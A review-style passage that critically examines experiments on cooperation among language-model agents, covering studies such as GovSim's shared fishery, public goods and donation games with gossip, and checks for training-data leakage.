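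These explanations are plausible, but the counts are small. The firmest result is that kin-focused agents survived in six of eight baseline runs but in none of the four with limited talk. If limiting talk made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The survival of universal agents in all four runs with hidden types is weaker evidence, since the corresponding probability is about 14%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that universal and reciprocal morality were the most stable, yet reciprocal agents survived no more often than selfish ones in the baseline. They also warn in their ethics section that selfish agents may outcompete moral ones when communication uses a lot of resources, but the table offers little support for this.

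Another problem is that selfish agents, by definition, didn't feed their young. Newborns started with very little health and usually needed food from a parent, so selfish lineages could have died out for lack of parental care even if refusing to cooperate with other adults had been advantageous. A fairer test of cooperation among peers would compare types that all feed their young.

Because every agent followed its assigned type, the study shows which instructions persist in this world, but not whether agents would start helping each other without such instructions. It suggests that prosocial types can manage without seeing each other's dispositions and with less communication, though no setting removed communication entirely.

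### A shared lake, with and without talk

Another 2024 experiment did test agents that could not talk to each other. *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues, introduced GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a lake with up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and normally discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If five agents take 10 tons each from a full lake, the 50 tons that remain grow back to 100. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, which is less than the 60 tons the agents want in the third.

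Most models exhausted the resource, and even the best had a survival rate below 54%. Without communication, agents overused the resource by 22%, so talking helped them use less. Talking could have let them agree on a limit, make promises or criticise whoever took too much, but the figure doesn't distinguish between these.

Asking agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did, which the researchers called universalisation, made the resource last four months longer. But the prompt also stated the largest catch that wouldn't reduce the stock, so it gave agents a calculation as well as a moral principle. Piatti and colleagues suspected that agents failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of a greedy catch. Some of the failures may therefore have come from poor foresight rather than a lack of concern for the group.

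Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated part of the experiment with three runs per condition. Large models sustained the fishery with or without the universalisation prompt, while smaller ones failed without it. They also mixed a strong model, DeepSeek-V3, with the weaker GPT-4o-mini and report that strong models can lead weaker ones to behave similarly. The GovSim experiments on social relations in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) use one model per team, because differences in ability could by themselves produce leadership, deference or exploitation.

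### Reasoning models and free-riding

Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Corrupted by Reasoning* that models that reason at length before answering cooperated less in a public goods game, the opposite of what we would expect if poor foresight were the problem. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round they received 20 tokens of game currency and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and one whose members couldn't. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and shared among its members. The agents couldn't talk, and their instructions gave them no goal.

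The four conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and none of their agents free-rode, which the researchers defined as contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The reasoning models contributed between 5.4 and 12.6 on average. Free-riding made up 69% of o1-mini's contributions and 51% of o1-preview's, but none of o3-mini's at its medium reasoning setting. o3-mini's average contribution rose with each increase in its reasoning, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6. So reasoning itself may not explain the gap between the two kinds of model, which also differ in their training.

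In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation, that reasoning models cooperate when it benefits them. They instructed each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff in a donation game where no pair met twice. Only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In one version, the recipient could then message the whole population about it, in a tone ranging from praise to strong criticism.

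Without this gossip, the four models that Zhu and colleagues class as reasoning models never cooperated. With it, their cooperation rates ranged from 69% to 100%. The four chat models cooperated 0–36% of the time without gossip and 60–99% with it. When the game had a known last round, where backward induction predicts no cooperation, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even with gossip, while some chat models went on helping.

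This may explain the free-riding too. Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' visible identities every round, so no agent could build a reputation, and a self-interested agent had less reason to contribute. The cleanest comparison is DeepSeek-V3.1, which Zhu and colleagues tested with its reasoning mode on and off. The mode made little difference in the game without a known end. Cooperation was 0% in both modes without gossip, and 100% and 94% with gossip.

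Gossip was necessary for most of these models because they had no other source of information about strangers. Vallinder and Hughes's agents had an automatic record and cooperated without gossip. But when Zhu and colleagues replaced gossip with a bare signal of 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents knew which number was good, and even then several models did worse than with gossip. When two defectors spread false reports, praising each other and slandering everyone else, most models compared the reports with their own experience and still earned more than the defectors.

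### Teams and roles

Tonini and Galke tested whether rivalry between groups supports cooperation. Six agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas under three conditions: as individuals, in two teams that met only each other, or in two teams whose members also played among themselves. Qwen3, a small open model, cooperated in 22%, 23% and 32% of rounds respectively. Phi-4 cooperated in 21%, 13% and 43%. A third model, Cogito, cooperated most when the teams met only each other, but it showed the least understanding of the game.

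The rise for Qwen3 and Phi-4 came mostly from matches between team-mates, whom agents in the second condition never met. The instructions also changed, from maximising only a personal score to maximising the team's score as well. An agent with that goal gains from cooperating with a team-mate, just as it would if it received the team's reward. The result therefore shows that these models can act on a shared goal they are given, but it does not show that rivalry leads them to adopt one.

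Language-model agents also divide work without central control. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies* (2026), a measure of how firmly agents had settled into separate tasks levelled off at 0.972 when they all had the same skills. When their skills were complementary, the measure rose faster and reached 0.985. Differences in ability therefore sped up specialisation but weren't needed for it. These results don't show whether specialists become more willing to help each other.

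Claims that altruistic roles emerge need closer scrutiny. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) reports that an unprogrammed altruistic role emerged among agents deciding whether to enter a bar. The evidence includes messages such as "Let's keep spreading good vibes and supporting each other". A model trained on human conversation can easily produce friendly language, so these messages don't show that an agent gave anything up. In other simulations, the designers create the differences between agents. *TerraLingua* (2026) notes that existing systems often produce diversity by assigning roles or goals, and its own agents have assigned personalities.

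### Recognising the game

All these agents may have been trained on accounts of the experiments they take part in. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raised this objection to a study in which language models seemed to develop shared conventions spontaneously. They showed 14 models the original instructions and asked each one ten times whether the set-up resembled any known theory. Most models' answers identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Fewer, but still many, predicted that the whole population would converge. The agents could therefore have been reproducing published results instead of discovering a convention.

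The test shows that a model can recognise the game when asked, but not that it relies on this knowledge during play. The instructions stated that matching choices earned 100 points and different choices lost 50, so a competent reasoner could work out the best move without having read about such games. The objection matters most when researchers treat the behaviour as a discovery about how societies form conventions, and less when they only want to know what these particular agents will do.

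Recognition also can't fully explain Vallinder and Hughes's results, because runs of the same model with the same instructions ended very differently. It could still explain why agents proposed reciprocal strategies from the start. Vallinder and Hughes add that some games may be more common in one model's training text than in another's, which would affect comparisons between models.

Renaming the game is the simplest control. Tonini and Galke called the choices "action a" and "action b", and Curvo and colleagues turned the fishery into a shared house where agents had to remove rubbish, while keeping the mathematics the same. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such disguises work, because a model can recognise the structure of the payoffs. Renaming still shows whether behaviour depends on loaded words. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026)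 describes a broader check that presents the same prisoner's dilemma in standard, moralised and risk-focused language and varies how agents are shown their history.

Changing the payoffs is more informative if it changes what an agent should do. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes a test that multiplies every payoff by the same number. This can show whether agents respond to the size of the stakes, but it leaves the incentives unchanged and the game just as recognisable. In Vallinder and Hughes's experiments, a donation was worth 2 times what the donor gave. They found the same pattern at 1.5 and 3 times, but donating still benefited the group in every case. At 0.5 times, donating would shrink the group's total resources, and an agent that kept giving would be acting out of habit.

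Zhu and colleagues came closer to such a test by varying whether the game had a known end and how much future payoffs counted. Reasoning models changed their behaviour roughly as theory predicts, so they weren't just repeating a rule that people should cooperate in donation games. But they might have been recalling the theory, which is also in their training text.

When every agent runs on the same model, each may cooperate partly because its partners interpret the situation as it does, much like the identical learners that changed strategy together. Willis and colleagues removed some of that similarity by mixing three models, and cooperation still survived in small groups. But all three models had probably learned from much of the same human writing, so even agents running on different models weren't fully independent.
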